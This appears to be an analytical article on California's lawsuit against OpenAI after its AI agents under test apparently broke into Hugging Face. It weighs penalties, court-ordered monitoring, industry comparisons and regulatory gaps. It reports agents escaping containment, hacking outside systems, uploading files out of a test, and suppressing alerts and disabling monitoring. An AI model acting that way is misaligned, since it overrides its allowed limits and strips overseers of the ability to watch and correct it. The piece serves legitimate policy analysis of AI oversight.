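California wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR reported that California was also seeking damages, but the title of the complaint lists only an end to the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

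The penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is about three minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. The company would have to commit 6,000 violations before the penalties matched the cost of a $30 million safety measure.

But a court could count the misleading statements instead. In a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of deceptive communications. If a judge counted one violation for each customer who received a false assurance about testing, OpenAI's penalties could be similarly large.

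A court order may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thinks the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. The public might never see that account if the parties settle.

The judge would have to decide what adequate monitoring is before writing an order, since neither of the two laws defines it. The judge could draw on OpenAI's own proposal for safety cases, which requires a training run to pause if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. If the order included a requirement like this, OpenAI could not drop it by revising a document.

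### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, The Vanguard USA, 2026).

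Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July and a fourth in September. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have. In October, the developer Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

The companies also share some weak practices. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave. An AI monitor can read far more than a person, but OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

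Showing that other developers had the same failing is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Although the case did not involve nuisance, a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable could reason the same way. Similar incidents elsewhere also do not help OpenAI against the claim that it misled the public, because that claim depends on what the company said about its own tests.

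If California sued only OpenAI, a competitor with equally weak containment would avoid the cost of fixing it. An order against OpenAI would put pressure on Anthropic, Google and Meta only if they expected to be sued too.

### The mechanisms compared

Hugging Face discovered the attack by monitoring its own systems, not through any of the mechanisms. The mechanisms differed in whether they covered the test, what they required and what happened afterwards.

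| Mechanism | Did it cover the test? | What did it require? | Consequence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | They identified OpenAI as a covered developer | Nothing about containment by themselves | None |
| Chip export rules | No, OpenAI used chips in the United States | Nothing relevant | None |
| OpenAI's own rules | Yes | Monitoring and secure test environments, according to the state | Two pauses and stricter rules |
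| Outside evaluators | Only with OpenAI's consent | Nothing | A public report by METR |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, because the Act exempts testing before release | Risk assessment and security, if it applies | Requests for information |
| SB 53 | It covered OpenAI, but the state said the attack was not reportable | Whatever OpenAI's published framework promised | No public enforcement |
| General California law | Yes, according to the state | No misleading claims and no unreasonable danger to the public | A lawsuit without a ruling |

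More advanced hardware checks might have revealed the escape. Ordinary readings from the chips would probably have shown only that they were running models, as OpenAI intended. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed would have recorded everything that entered or left the data centre, so an inspector could have found connections that OpenAI had not declared, but only after the attack. Nobody has yet installed such a device for a regulator.

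Employees had a better chance of noticing weak monitoring before the attack, and two of them warned OpenAI's executives about it. California now alleges that the company discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. A warning to the state might have led officials to ask questions, but SB 53 gives them no power to inspect a test environment.

Some remedies that companies and lawmakers proposed in September would not have helped much either. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits, embedded evaluators and a Senate bill on developers' duty of care do not address how companies build and secure test environments. It adds that large developers can afford these requirements more easily than smaller competitors. The first objection is strongest against an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its framework. An embedded evaluator, however, could ask to see the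 test environment, and OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 directly addresses monitoring during tests.

Criminal law probably could not be used against OpenAI for the attack. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the agents to break into Hugging Face. The state's case, however, is that the company was careless about a danger it could foresee.

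Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but those losses are likely to be small compared with the danger the attack revealed. If the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million and the company had a 60 percent chance of winning, OpenAI would expect to pay $3 million, a tenth of the safety measure's $30 million cost. The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant for this kind of case, but no state appears to have adopted them.
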